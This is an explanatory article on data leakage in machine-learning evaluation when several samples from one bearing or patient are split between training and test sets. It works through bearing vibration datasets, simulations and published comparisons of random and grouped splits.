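# Data leakage from samples of the same physical unit, and grouped splitting as its remedy

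## Samples, physical units and what a test score estimates

Data leakage in machine learning occurs when a model can raise its test score by using information that will not help it in practice. One common form arises when many samples come from the same physical unit, such as a machine part or a patient, and a random split puts samples from that unit in both the training and test data. Grouped splitting, the usual remedy, assigns all samples from a unit to either the training data or the test data.

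An engineer records ten seconds of vibration from a ball bearing with a small pit in one of its rings, running in an electric motor at 1,750 revolutions per minute. She cuts the recording into ten one-second segments, labels each of them "faulty", trains a model on eight and tests it on the other two. Every segment covers about 29 turns of the shaft, with the same pit, the same motor and the same sensor in the same spot. If the model labels both test segments "faulty", it gets the same score whether it has learned what a pit does to vibration or only the sound of this one bearing in this one motor, since everything with that sound was labeled "faulty" in training.

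In this example the bearing is the *unit*, the physical source of a set of samples. The ten seconds of data are a *recording*, one continuous measurement of one unit under one set of conditions. Each one-second piece is a *segment*, or window, and the model takes each segment as one sample. In data from people, the unit is normally a person.

### How a bearing fault shows in vibration

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft. An inner ring (or race) sits on the shaft, an outer ring sits in the housing, and balls or rollers run between them, kept apart by a cage. A defect in one of these parts strikes its neighbours repeatedly as the shaft turns. *A Low Complexity Rolling Bearing Diagnosis Technique Based on Machine Learning* (Fort, Landi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a train of short vibrations that each ring at the natural frequency of the surrounding metal and die away.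 The rate of the impacts depends on the damaged part, the bearing's geometry and the speed of the shaft. For a test rig whose shaft turns 25 times a second, *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) gives about 76 impacts a second for a defect in the outer ring and 123 for one in the inner ring.

A diagnostic model should pick up patterns like these, but the signal also contains other information. Its strength varies with the load, the speed and the distance from the impact to the sensor, and the machine's structure damps some of it. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adds that taking a test rig apart to change the bearing often alters the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. A recording therefore partly reflects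 the particular bearing, how it was mounted and the machine around it.

### Training sets, test sets and scores

A researcher fits a model to a *training set* of labelled samples. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that performance on those same samples is a poor measure of the model, because one that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly and be useless on anything new. The researcher therefore keeps some samples out of training as a *test set*. Many researchers also keep a *validation set* for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set plays no part in the choice.

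A single division leaves less data for training, and the score depends partly on which samples happened to fall in the test set. *Cross-validation* eases both problems. The researcher divides the data into *k* parts, called folds, then trains on all but one and tests on that one, repeating this until every fold has been the test set. The reported score is the average over the *k* tests.

*Accuracy* is the share of test samples that the model labels correctly. It depends on the mix of classes. If one sample in ten is faulty, a model that labels every sample "healthy" has an accuracy of 90% but detects no faults. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on this mix. For a model that gives each sample a number, higher for a more likely fault, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy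 one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of faults the model detects against the share of healthy samples it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, use models that make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each type of fault. A bearing is healthy if every prediction is no. They report the *macro AUROC*, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each fault type. Their paper is the main source on bearings for what follows.

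### Rows in a table are not units

A test score is an average over a limited set of samples. It stands in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the model's average performance over all the samples it might meet. For a model $f$ and a loss $L$ that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, that quantity is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)],$$

where $P$ is the distribution from which inputs $x$ and labels $y$ come. One minus the accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of $R(f)$ if all the samples, in training and test alike, are independent draws from $P$. This is the assumption of independent and identically distributed data, or i.i.d. for short.

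Many segments recorded from one bearing are not independent samples, because they all share whatever is peculiar to that bearing. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of several medical samples taken from each patient. A teaching notebook, *cross validation grouping*, uses handwritten digits. Each person wrote the same digits several times, so after shuffling, a model can learn how a particular writer forms a seven and then be tested on other sevens by that writer.

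With data like these there are two quantities to estimate. If $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are the bearings in the training set and $u$ is a fresh one, they are

$$R_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),y)\mid u_j], \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),y)\mid u].$$

$R_{\text{known}}$ is the error rate on further segments from bearings in the training data, and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the error rate on bearings outside it. A random split of the segments estimates something close to $R_{\text{known}}$. The estimate may be very precise, but that does not make it a good estimate of $R_{\text{new}}$. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeating such a split many times makes the score more stable but still does not test the model on new people.

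Extra rows do not add independent units. Baygin and colleagues count 600 EEG epochs (short stretches of brain-wave recording) from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. If a person contributed 20 epochs, even leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one sample at a time and trains on all the others, keeps 19 of them in the training set. The same applies to machines. The bearing experiment in *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) has 360 windows from 90 recordings of 15 bearings. For a claim about new bearings, the sample size is 15, or five for each of the three classes.

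The quantity to estimate depends on what the model is for. Baygin and colleagues advise first deciding what will be new when the model is used (a record, a person, a session, a device or a medical centre), then choosing the split. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) builds this choice into a benchmark for bearings. One scenario trains on three motor loads and tests on a fourth, which suits an operator who wants to know whether a model will work when a familiar machine runs under a different load. Another trains on small and medium faults and tests on larger ones. In a third, four named bearings appear only in the test set.

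In fault diagnosis, performance on new bearings usually matters most. By the time anyone has labelled examples of a fault in a bearing, someone has already found the fault, and the maintenance staff will probably replace the bearing, so the next fault will occur in a different one. Matania and colleagues think it very unlikely that the new fault's exact shape will match any fault in the training set.

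### Four ways to split

Two kinds of split fall between a random split and a grouped one, and both can look stricter than they are. In the Paderborn dataset, for example, Lessmeier and colleagues ran each bearing under four combinations of speed, torque and radial force. They planned 20 four-second recordings under each combination, for a total of 80 recordings per bearing, all with the same label.

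A *random split* cuts the 80 recordings into segments, shuffles them and assigns them to the training and test sets. Segments of the same four-second recording end up in both sets, which is *segment-level leakage*. Vieira and colleagues use the term even for segments that do not overlap in time, because the signal around them is continuous and the model can learn features of that one recording. Overlap makes the leakage worse. The pipeline in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) at first cut windows of 1,024 values with 50% overlap, pooled them and split them at random, so a training window and a test window could share half their raw values. The team discovered this in a later audit and switched to holding out a whole operating condition.

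A *repetition-wise split* keeps each recording whole, for example by putting repetitions 1 to 16 in the training set and 17 to 20 in the test set. This removes segment-level leakage, but the test recordings still come from the same bearing as the training recordings, at the same speed and load, and in some datasets nobody took the rig apart between recordings. This is *unit-level leakage*, where different recordings of one unit appear in the training and test sets. A random split has both kinds of leakage.

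Under a *condition-wise split*, the recordings at 1,500 revolutions per minute might go to training and those at 900 to the test. The change of speed shifts the impact rates, but both sets come from the same bearing. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, describe this problem in splits by motor load, which are common in research on transferring models between operating conditions. The experimenters had reused each faulty bearing at every load, so a split by load leaves every bearing on both sides. How much a model gains from this has to be tested by experiment, because a bearing's signature might not survive the change of condition. A condition-wise split is acceptable if it is reported as one. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), for instance, describes its tests on the same dataset as tests of a change in operating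 conditions and not of independent bearings.

A *grouped split* puts all 80 recordings in either the training set or the test set. This removes both levels of leakage, and a researcher can combine it with a change of operating condition. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition*, for example, holds out some of the bearings and one operating condition together.

A physical unit shared between training and test data inflates the score when it has the same label in both. Vieira and colleagues do not count a shared bearing as leakage if its labels differ, for example healthy in training and faulty in the test. A model that recognised the bearing would then give the wrong answer, so sharing it makes the test harder.

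### Three public bearing datasets

Much of the evidence on bearings comes from three public datasets, made at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The Ottawa dataset is also called UORED-VAFCLS.

| | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bearings | One pair | 6 | 20, before their faults developed |
| Damaged bearings | 18 with faults of 7, 14 or 21 mils; a few with larger ones | 12 with artificial damage, 14 worn in accelerated lifetime tests | The same 20, each at a developing and a faulty stage |
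| Place of the fault | Inner race, outer race, ball | Inner ring, outer ring, or both | Inner race, outer race, ball, cage |
| Operating conditions | Four motor loads, 0 to 3 horsepower | Four settings of speed, torque and force | One speed; 400 newtons of load, or none for ball faults |
| Recordings per bearing, state and condition | Usually one, with a sensor at each end of the motor | 20 | One |
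| Length and sampling rate | About 10 s at 12 or 48 kHz | 4 s at 64 kHz | 10 s at 42 kHz |

The CWRU experimenters used electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks, to make faults from 7 to 40 mils (thousandths of an inch) in diameter, according to Case School of Engineering's *Apparatus & Procedures*. For a given fault type at a given end of the motor, each size is a different bearing. Splitting by fault size therefore separates the faulty bearings, but a test bearing with the same fault type at the same end as a training bearing always has a different fault size. The healthy data are harder to split. Case School of Engineering's *Normal Baseline Data* lists four recordings, one for each load, and all four come from the same pair of bearings. Rosa and colleagues conclude that any division of these recordings between training and test sets causes leakage, so a researcher has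 to keep them all in one set or find another way to avoid the leak.

Paderborn is much larger, and it is the only one of the three with enough repetitions for all four kinds of split. Lessmeier and colleagues used one size of ball bearing from several manufacturers. They made the artificial damage by spark erosion, drilling and engraving, and produced the natural damage by running bearings under excessive load with oil that was too thin. Vieira and colleagues exclude the bearings with artificial damage and the three with faults in both rings, which leaves 17 bearings and 1,360 recordings.

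In both datasets the recordings far outnumber the faults. Matania and colleagues count 2,493 recordings and 26 distinct faults in Paderborn, and 416 recordings and 12 distinct faults in CWRU. Their fault count for CWRU is lower than the 18 faulty bearings in the table, which follows Vieira and colleagues in counting physical bearings. Either count gives more than twenty recordings per fault.

The Ottawa set has the fewest recordings, 60, and the most varied history for each bearing. Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard (2023), in *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration*, ran 20 bearings from healthy to failed, five for each type of fault, and kept three recordings of each bearing, one per stage. Some researchers treat the stage as the condition and split by it, so recordings of the developing fault go into training and recordings of the full fault go into the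 test. The same bearings, with the same fault types, then appear in both.

Grouping by bearing prevents that, but it leaves another problem in the Ottawa data. Sehri and colleagues changed to a different bearing model after the first five tests, and according to the dataset's numbering, those five bearings are the ones with inner-race faults. They also recorded the ball faults, and only those, without load. *When Labels Are Scarce* keeps all stages of a bearing together and still lists both overlaps as limitations. A classifier could identify inner-race faults by the bearing model, or ball faults by the missing load, and it would do just as well on bearings outside its training data because the same overlaps exist in the test set.

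## How a model comes to recognise the unit: theory and simulation

A bearing's own signature helps a model only on other samples of the same bearing, unlike the overlaps in the Ottawa data. The model can use this signature without being told which bearing a sample came from. If the segments of one bearing lie close together in feature space and apart from those of other bearings, a flexible model can assign the right label to that small region without learning anything about faults. How much this raises the score under a random split depends partly on whether each unit has one label or several.

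### One label per unit, or several

All the recordings of a Paderborn bearing have the same label, and so, normally, do all the samples from one person in a study of Parkinson's disease. A model that recognises the unit can therefore predict the label from that alone, which researchers call *identity confounding*. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, describe the extreme case, in which all the samples from a unit are identical. A random split then puts copies of one sample in both the training and the test set. Samples from a real unit are only similar, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree.

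In other datasets a unit has several labels. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, used smartphone recordings of 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walched and climbed up and down stairs. They found that a random split inflated the score here too. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, used photographs of celebrities, about 20 of each, labelled as smiling or not. Recognising the celebrity helps a model even though it does not reveal whether a given photograph shows a smile, because one person's smiles look more like each other than like a stranger's.

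Suppose a phone reduces its owner's movement to a single number. Ann's is 1.0 when she walks and 1.4 when she climbs stairs. Ben has a heavier step, so his are 1.5 and 1.9. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test sample the label of the closest training sample, makes no mistakes if the training set has other samples of both people doing both activities. If Ben is left out of the training set, the classifier labels his walking as climbing, because 1.5 is closest to Ann's 1.4, but it still labels his climbing correctly. If Ann is left out instead, it labels her climbing as walking, because 1.4 is closest to Ben's 1.5, but gets her walking right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though each person appears equally often under both labels, so identity alone doesn't predict the activity.

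### Four people and their walking speeds

For data with one label per person, Saeb and colleagues give an example with four people and one feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and the example assumes that their speed never varies. Under a random split, when a record from the slower healthy person is in the test set, up to nine other records from that person are in the training set, all at 0.4 and labelled healthy. Nobody with the disease walks at that speed, so the speed determines the label. They put the accuracy at 100% for the random split and at "roughly 50%" when the test person is absent from training.

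They do not name a classifier, and the second figure depends on which one is used. The table covers three simple ones. The cut-offs label anyone faster than the given speed healthy and everyone else ill.

| Classifier | People it labels correctly, random split | People it labels correctly, each left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at 0.5 m/s | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cut-off midway between the averages of the two groups in training | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4, with one tie |
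| Nearest neighbour | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The fixed cut-off learns nothing from the data, so the split makes no difference. It gets the fast healthy person and the slow ill person right and the other two wrong. The midway cut-off learns only one number, which is too little to store a separate answer for each of the four people. (The tie comes from leaving out the fastest walker, after which both groups average 0.4.) Only the nearest-neighbour classifier can do that, and only its score collapses. Leakage in the data therefore inflates a score only if the model has the capacity to use it.

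The 0% in the last row is no better an estimate than the 100%. From slowest to fastest, the four people are ill, healthy, ill and healthy, so everyone's closest neighbour belongs to the other group. If walking speed were unrelated to the disease, the same classifier would be right about half the time when tested on many new people. Four people are too few to estimate the true accuracy, but enough to show that the random split's 100% does not measure how well the classifier diagnoses the disease.

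### The shared unit as extra covariance

Yuval and Rosset give a general formula for the gap. It applies to many loss functions, and it is easiest to follow for plain mistakes. Let $y$ be 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one, and let $\hat y$ be the model's label. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which one can write as

$$L(y,\hat y) = \hat y + y - 2\,\hat y\,y.$$

Now compare the average loss in cross-validation with the average loss on new samples. Suppose the share of ill people is the same in both, and the model calls the same share of samples ill in both. The first two terms then cancel in the subtraction, and only the product remains:

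$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{cv}} = 2\,\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{cv}}, y) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}})\big].$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Cross-validation underestimates the error by twice the extra covariance between prediction and label that arises because the test samples are related to the training set. For the nearest-neighbour classifier and the four walkers, the prediction always equals the label under the random split, so the covariance is 0.25. When the test person is left out of training, the prediction is always the opposite of the label, and the covariance is −0.25. Twice the difference is 1, which matches the rise in the error rate from 0 to 1.

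Yuval and Rosset then split each covariance into a part the features explain and a part they do not. The explained part is the same for old and new units, so it cancels. For a completely new unit the unexplained part is zero, so the whole bias is the covariance that shared units create. This last step assumes that a test sample's features relate to the training features in the same way whether its unit is old or new. Vibration data probably violate this assumption, since segments from a known bearing lie unusually close to its training segments. The equation above requires only that the two shares match.

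The same algebra shows when cross-validation is unbiased. A theorem in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) establishes that there is no bias if the test samples have the same statistical relation to the training samples as future samples will have to the data in hand. Cross-validation can therefore suit correlated data, although it is often dismissed as unsuitable in general. A researcher who wants $R_{\text{known}}$, the error rate on further samples from the training units, can split at random, even though samples within a unit are strongly correlated.

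### A simulated disease in simulated people

The formula does not tell anyone how large the extra covariance is. To see what it depends on, Saeb and colleagues simulated a study in which they knew every ingredient. The value of feature $n$ in record $r$ of person $s$ is

$$x_{s,r,n} = \underbrace{a\,\beta_s}_{\text{disease}} + \underbrace{b\,u_{s,n}}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{c\,v_{s,r,n}}_{\text{record}} + \underbrace{d\,\varepsilon_n}_{\text{everybody}}.$$

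The label that a model has to predict is $\beta_s$.

- $\beta_s$ is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. It shifts every feature by the same amount. With $a = 0.5$, the two groups are 1 apart on average. This is the only term that contains the disease.
- $u_{s,n}$ is a random number that the simulation draws once for each person and feature, and then keeps for all of that person's records. It is the person's signature, and $b$ sets its strength.
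- $v_{s,r,n}$ is a fresh random number for every record. It stands for the way one person varies from record to record, and $c$ sets its strength.
- $\varepsilon_n$ shifts a feature equally for everybody. It has a small weight, $d = 0.1$, and contains no information about who is ill.

All three random terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated data covered between 4 and 32 people, half of them patients, with 100 records per person and ten features per record. Saeb and colleagues varied $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. At each setting they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the data and tested it on the other half. They split the data once at random and once by person, and repeated the procedure ten times. They also generated ten more people from the same formula and tested every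 trained forest on them to measure the true error on new people.

When $b$ and $c$ were both small, the disease dominated the features and both splits gave low errors. The errors diverged as the signature grew. With few people in the data, raising $b$ alone steeply increased the error under the grouped split but did not change the error under the random split, because the forest had been trained on samples from nearly everyone. With more people, a stronger signature raised both errors, though the random split's error stayed lower.

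The random split greatly underestimated the true error, while the grouped split gave a close estimate that also followed the true error as the number of people changed. The random split's gap was widest with the fewest people and narrowed as the number grew, but it had still not closed at 32 people. Saeb and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the difficulty of telling more people apart by ten features, which reduces how much a forest gains from identifying individuals. Another likely reason is that a forest trained on more people can predict better for new ones, because individual differences begin to average out while the effects of the disease remain.

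The grouped split's error had to match the true error, apart from chance and small differences in the mix of patients, because the held-out people and the ten new people came from the same formula and were classified by the same forests. We learn more from the random split's behaviour, in particular that its optimism depends on $b$ and on the number of people.

### When labels vary within the unit

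Everyone in that simulation had one label. Hornung and colleagues simulated units whose samples have different outcomes, and the outcome was a number instead of a class. For sample $i$ of unit $m$, with five features $x_1,\dots,x_5$, it was

$$y^{(mi)} = x_1^{(mi)} + x_2^{(mi)} - x_3^{(mi)} + b_{m1} + b_{m2}\,x_1^{(mi)} + \epsilon^{(mi)}.$$

The last two features have no effect. The term $b_{m1}$ raises or lowers all of a unit's outcomes, $b_{m2}$ changes the first feature's effect in that unit, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hornung and colleagues fitted linear models and random forests and measured the mean squared error with five-fold cross-validation, using both random splits and splits by unit.

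When all the features varied freely from sample to sample, the random split gave a slightly lower error than the grouped split with 10 units, and there was no notable difference with 50. The gap was much larger in the Saeb simulation. It seems to have been small here because the features did not show which unit a sample came from. Each unit had its own effect on the outcome, but a model had no way to match a sample to its unit's effect.

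In two other versions, one feature was constant within each unit, as family income is for the members of a household. The random split then gave considerably lower errors than the grouped split in many settings, again more so with 10 units than with 50. A constant feature can identify the unit. A random forest can isolate the samples with a particular income and predict that household's average outcome, which is right for its other members but useless for a different household.

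Hornung and colleagues point to two aspects of the Saeb design that would widen the gap. Labels are constant within each person, and feature values are centred on each person's own average. In a bearing dataset like Paderborn, labels are constant within each bearing by construction. Only testing can show whether, and how clearly, its features also identify the bearing.

### Forty-eight simulated bearings

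Vieira and colleagues simulated the bearing case so that the best possible accuracy is known exactly, and any score above it must come from something other than fault diagnosis. The simulation has 48 bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples each. Each sample has 51 features, which one can think of as a neural network's output after processing the vibration signal.

Three features depend on the fault, averaging 0 in a healthy bearing and 1.5 in a faulty one. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing. Each bearing averages 8 on its own identity feature and 0 on the other 47. Every feature has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

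For a bearing that was not in the training set, the identity features contain nothing useful. Its own identity feature was pure noise throughout training, so a model has no grounds for linking a high value there to either label. Only the three fault features are left. With equal numbers of healthy and faulty samples, the most accurate rule is to choose the label under which the observed values are more likely. Write $A = 1.5$ for the offset and $N = 3$ for the number of fault features. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is

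$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{x_i^2}{2} - \frac{(x_i-A)^2}{2}\right] = A\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{NA^2}{2},$$

which is positive exactly when the average $\bar x$ of the three features is above $A/2 = 0.75$. So the best rule is to average the three features and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75.

The average of three features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. In a faulty bearing it centres on 1.5, and in a healthy one on 0. The cut-off is 0.75 from either centre, or about 1.30 standard deviations. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below $z$ standard deviations above its mean, the accuracy is

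$$\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1.5\cdot\sqrt{3}\big) \approx \Phi(1.30) \approx 0.903.$$

No classifier can do better than 90.3% on new bearings, except by luck on a finite test set.

On further samples from the training bearings, a model can exceed the 90.3% limit, which applies to the harder task where the bearing's history is unknown. The simplest way to recognise a bearing is to find the largest of the 48 identity features. The true bearing's feature averages 8 and the others average 0, so this method names the wrong bearing less than once in a million samples. A model that remembers each bearing's label will then be almost perfect without using the fault features at all.

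The same reasoning gives a limit for the Saeb simulation. Apart from the small shift that everybody shares, a single record from a new person has ten features, each with a disease effect of 0.5 in one direction or the other and a variance of $b^2 + c^2$. The best possible accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{b^2+c^2}}\right).$$

The two kinds of variation lower the limit equally. It is about 79% both with a strong signature and steady records ($b = 2$, $c = 0.1$) and with a weak signature and erratic records ($b = 0.1$, $c = 2$). Under a random split, however, the two cases differ greatly. In the first, two people's averages typically lie about 9 apart, while a person's records stay within about 0.3 of their own average, so the model can easily recognise people and its accuracy on a leaking test can approach 100%. In the second, the records scatter so widely that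 the model can hardly recognise anyone, so it gains little from the random split.

### How leakage reversed a ranking

Vieira and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on varying numbers of the simulated bearings. The logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The decision tree checks at most three conditions in a row, each on one feature. The researchers tested both classifiers on new samples from the training bearings and on samples from other bearings.

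When the same bearings appeared in training and test, both classifiers scored too high. Logistic regression exceeded the 90.3% limit and looked like the better model. On bearings outside the training set, the decision tree was more accurate whenever training used four or more bearings, so a researcher who relied on the leaking test would have chosen the wrong classifier.

The reason is how each model can use the identity features. Logistic regression has a separate weight for each of them, so it can give a positive weight to the feature of every faulty training bearing and a negative weight to that of every healthy one. Suppose there are eight training bearings and these eight weights are as large as the weights on the three fault features. For a known bearing, the identity feature then adds 8 to the margin of 2.25 from the fault features, against noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{11}$,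 or about 3.3. The accuracy is $\Phi(10.25/3.3)$, about 99.9%. For a new bearing, the 8 disappears but the noise from the eight identity features remains, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2.25/3.3)$, about 75%, which is well below the limit.

A shallow tree can't do this for many bearings, because a question about an identity feature picks out only one bearing and a tree with three levels has only seven questions. But if there are only two training bearings, one healthy and one faulty, a single identity question separates them perfectly, and the tree learns nothing that would help on a third. With many bearings, an identity question sorts only a small part of the training data, while a question about a fault feature helps with all of it, so the tree favours the fault features. A tree that compares each of the three fault features with 0.75 and goes with the majority is right about 87% of the time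 on new bearings.

More training bearings also helped logistic regression, for a similar reason. Each identity weight improves the fit for only one bearing, so it helps less as the number of bearings rises, while a weight on a fault feature is useful for all of them. In the simulation, both classifiers became more accurate on other bearings as the number of training bearings rose, and the inflation shrank.

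Cross-validation can reverse a ranking even when a unit has more than one label and its signature is smaller. Yuval and Rosset simulated 2,000 training sets, each with 110 yes-or-no outcomes from ten units on five days. Every unit and every day shifted the chance of a "yes" by its own random amount, so a unit could have outcomes of both kinds. They used logistic regression with two, seven or all ten of the relevant features to predict outcomes with new unit and day effects. They scored the three versions by cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happens. Ordinary cross-validation ranked the versions in exactly the reverse of their true order. When they added the estimated bias to each score, the order was correct.

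Models that are better at memorising units gain more from a leak, so leakage makes comparisons between models unreliable as well as inflating their scores. If it added the same five points to every model, a reader could discount all the published scores and still trust the comparisons.

### The strength of the signature is an assumption

In all of these simulations, the researchers chose how strongly a unit's identity would show in its samples. Vieira and colleagues set the identity offset at 8 and the fault offset at 1.5, and gave every bearing its own feature that no other bearing affects. If the identity offset were 1 instead of 8, the largest of the 48 identity features would usually belong to the wrong bearing, and a model would gain far less from memorising. We cannot tell from the simulation which value is closer to that of a real bearing on a test rig.

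Saeb and colleagues were more careful here, since they tried a range of strengths. When they compare different numbers of people, however, they average the error over all the values of $b$ and $c$, as if each combination were equally common. A range that stopped at 0.5 instead of 2 would have given a different average gap. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents several views of the paper by Saeb and colleagues. Max Little, who had reviewed that paper, calls the simulation "just a toy model", carefully built to bring out identity confounding. Little adds that the evidence is indirect, because it consists of prediction errors rather than a direct check on how real data depend on the person. Little also proposes a different statistical model under which the case for grouped splitting fails.

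The criticism is fair about the size of the effect but not about the mechanism, which follows from the algebra whenever a unit leaves any signature in its samples and the model is flexible enough to learn it. A simulation can show that accuracy on a leaking test may exceed the best possible accuracy on new units, or that such a test may rank two models in the wrong order. The signatures in a real bearing dataset determine how far the score falls when the training and test sets no longer share bearings, so only an experiment on those recordings can measure the drop.

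## Comparing random and grouped splits on the same data

In the most direct experiment, researchers score one learning method on one dataset under a random split, then again under a grouped split. They have done this with data on bearings, battery cells, body movement, voices, heartbeats and brain signals. The grouped score is nearly always lower, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points.

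### Bearings

Most of the comparisons on bearings date from 2022 to 2024. In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) tested six diagnosis methods on the Paderborn data and on a dataset from McMaster University. Each method pairs frequency analysis or envelope analysis with one of three ways of condensing the results. Frequency analysis measures how strongly the machine vibrates at each frequency. Envelope analysis traces how the ringing after each impact swells and fades, which makes the rate of the impacts easier to detect. Either one produces a long list of numbers, which the method condenses into a few weighted sums. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the sums that vary most across the samples, and linear discriminant analysis chooses those that best separate the fault classes. Supervised PCA also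 takes the labels into account.

Wheat and colleagues split the data in three ways. The run-to-run split separates repeated runs of the same bearing (a repetition-wise split), the day-to-day split separates recording days, and the part-to-part split separates bearings. Accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on the split. They attribute this to a previously unknown shift in the vibration, in addition to accepted causes such as a different bearing model, operating condition or sensor position. They do not expect the excellent results of frequency analysis on the McMaster data to be repeated elsewhere.

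None of these methods is a large neural network. Even a weighted sum, one of the simplest models in machine learning, can pick out the frequencies peculiar to one bearing if it has enough inputs, much as logistic regression used the identity features of the 48 simulated bearings.

Matania and colleagues used far fewer inputs. They described each signal segment by its mean, variance, average absolute value and kurtosis, a measure of how spiky the signal is. They gave these four numbers to a nearest-neighbour classifier and to a random forest of 300 trees, on both CWRU and Paderborn. They randomly split first the segments and then whole recordings, with ten-fold cross-validation each time. Finally, they left out one fault at a time, along with all its recordings.

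On CWRU, randomly splitting segments gave an accuracy close to 90%. Splitting by recording gave a much lower accuracy, and leaving out whole faults lowered it below that of always predicting the most common class in the training data. On Paderborn, splitting by recording still gave a high score, which fell only when whole faults were left out. The results probably differ because Paderborn has 20 recordings of each bearing under each condition, so a test recording has many near-copies in the training set. CWRU usually has only one, so the training recordings most similar to a test recording come from other motor loads.

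The choice of inputs explains much of the collapse in accuracy. None of the four numbers directly measures how often the impacts occur, which is the main difference between a fault in the inner ring and one in the outer ring. The mean has little to do with the bearing. A machine that stays in place has an average acceleration of zero, so any other value is mostly sensor offset. These inputs contain little information about the type of fault, yet they were enough for nearly 90% accuracy when the training set included other segments of the same recording.

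Matania and colleagues conclude that both models probably learned nothing about fault types. They may well be right, but a very low score is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out a fault also removes examples of its type from training. If the 12 CWRU faults divide evenly into three types, only 3 of the 11 faults left in training have the same type as the test fault. A model that copied the label of a random training fault would then be right 27% of the time, not 33%.

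Two earlier teams had compared splits on CWRU, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox in 2022 and Abburi and colleagues in 2023. Vieira and colleagues report that Abburi's team trained conventional classifiers to distinguish healthy bearings and three types of fault. The split by bearing consistently gave worse results than the random split on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of samples given a label that really belong to that class, recall is the share of samples in the class that the model finds, and F1 combines the two:

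$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Both teams left a leak in their stricter split. They divided the healthy recordings by motor load, but all of those recordings come from one pair of bearings. A model could therefore separate healthy from faulty bearings in the test by learning the sound of that pair and calling everything else faulty. The measured gap is probably too small as a result, especially for fault detection. Vieira and colleagues describe accuracy falling from near 100% to around 40–60%, depending on the set-up, across the studies by Hendriks, Abburi, Matania and Wheat.

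Some researchers have reported high scores under a grouped split. Lessmeier and colleagues kept bearings apart when they introduced the Paderborn dataset in 2016, and they reported 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues mention two later studies that also report strong results on this dataset, apparently with a strict split by bearing. These works explain clearly how to split the data, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce the results. If 98.3% is right, a good enough method can score almost as well on Paderborn under a grouped split as under a random one. That is hard to reconcile with the large drops that Wheat and Matania found there, although Matania's method used only four inputs and was not a good one.

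The benchmark by Knap and colleagues has more recent figures. It allows a rough comparison between tests on bearings seen in training, but under a new condition, and tests on new bearings, though it has no random split. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. XGBoost, one of the four methods, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

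| Method | CWRU, new load | CWRU, new fault size | Paderborn, new operating condition | Paderborn, new bearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0.355 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.186 | 0.397 | 0.282 |
| XGBoost | 0.994 | 0.370 | 0.491 | 0.268 |
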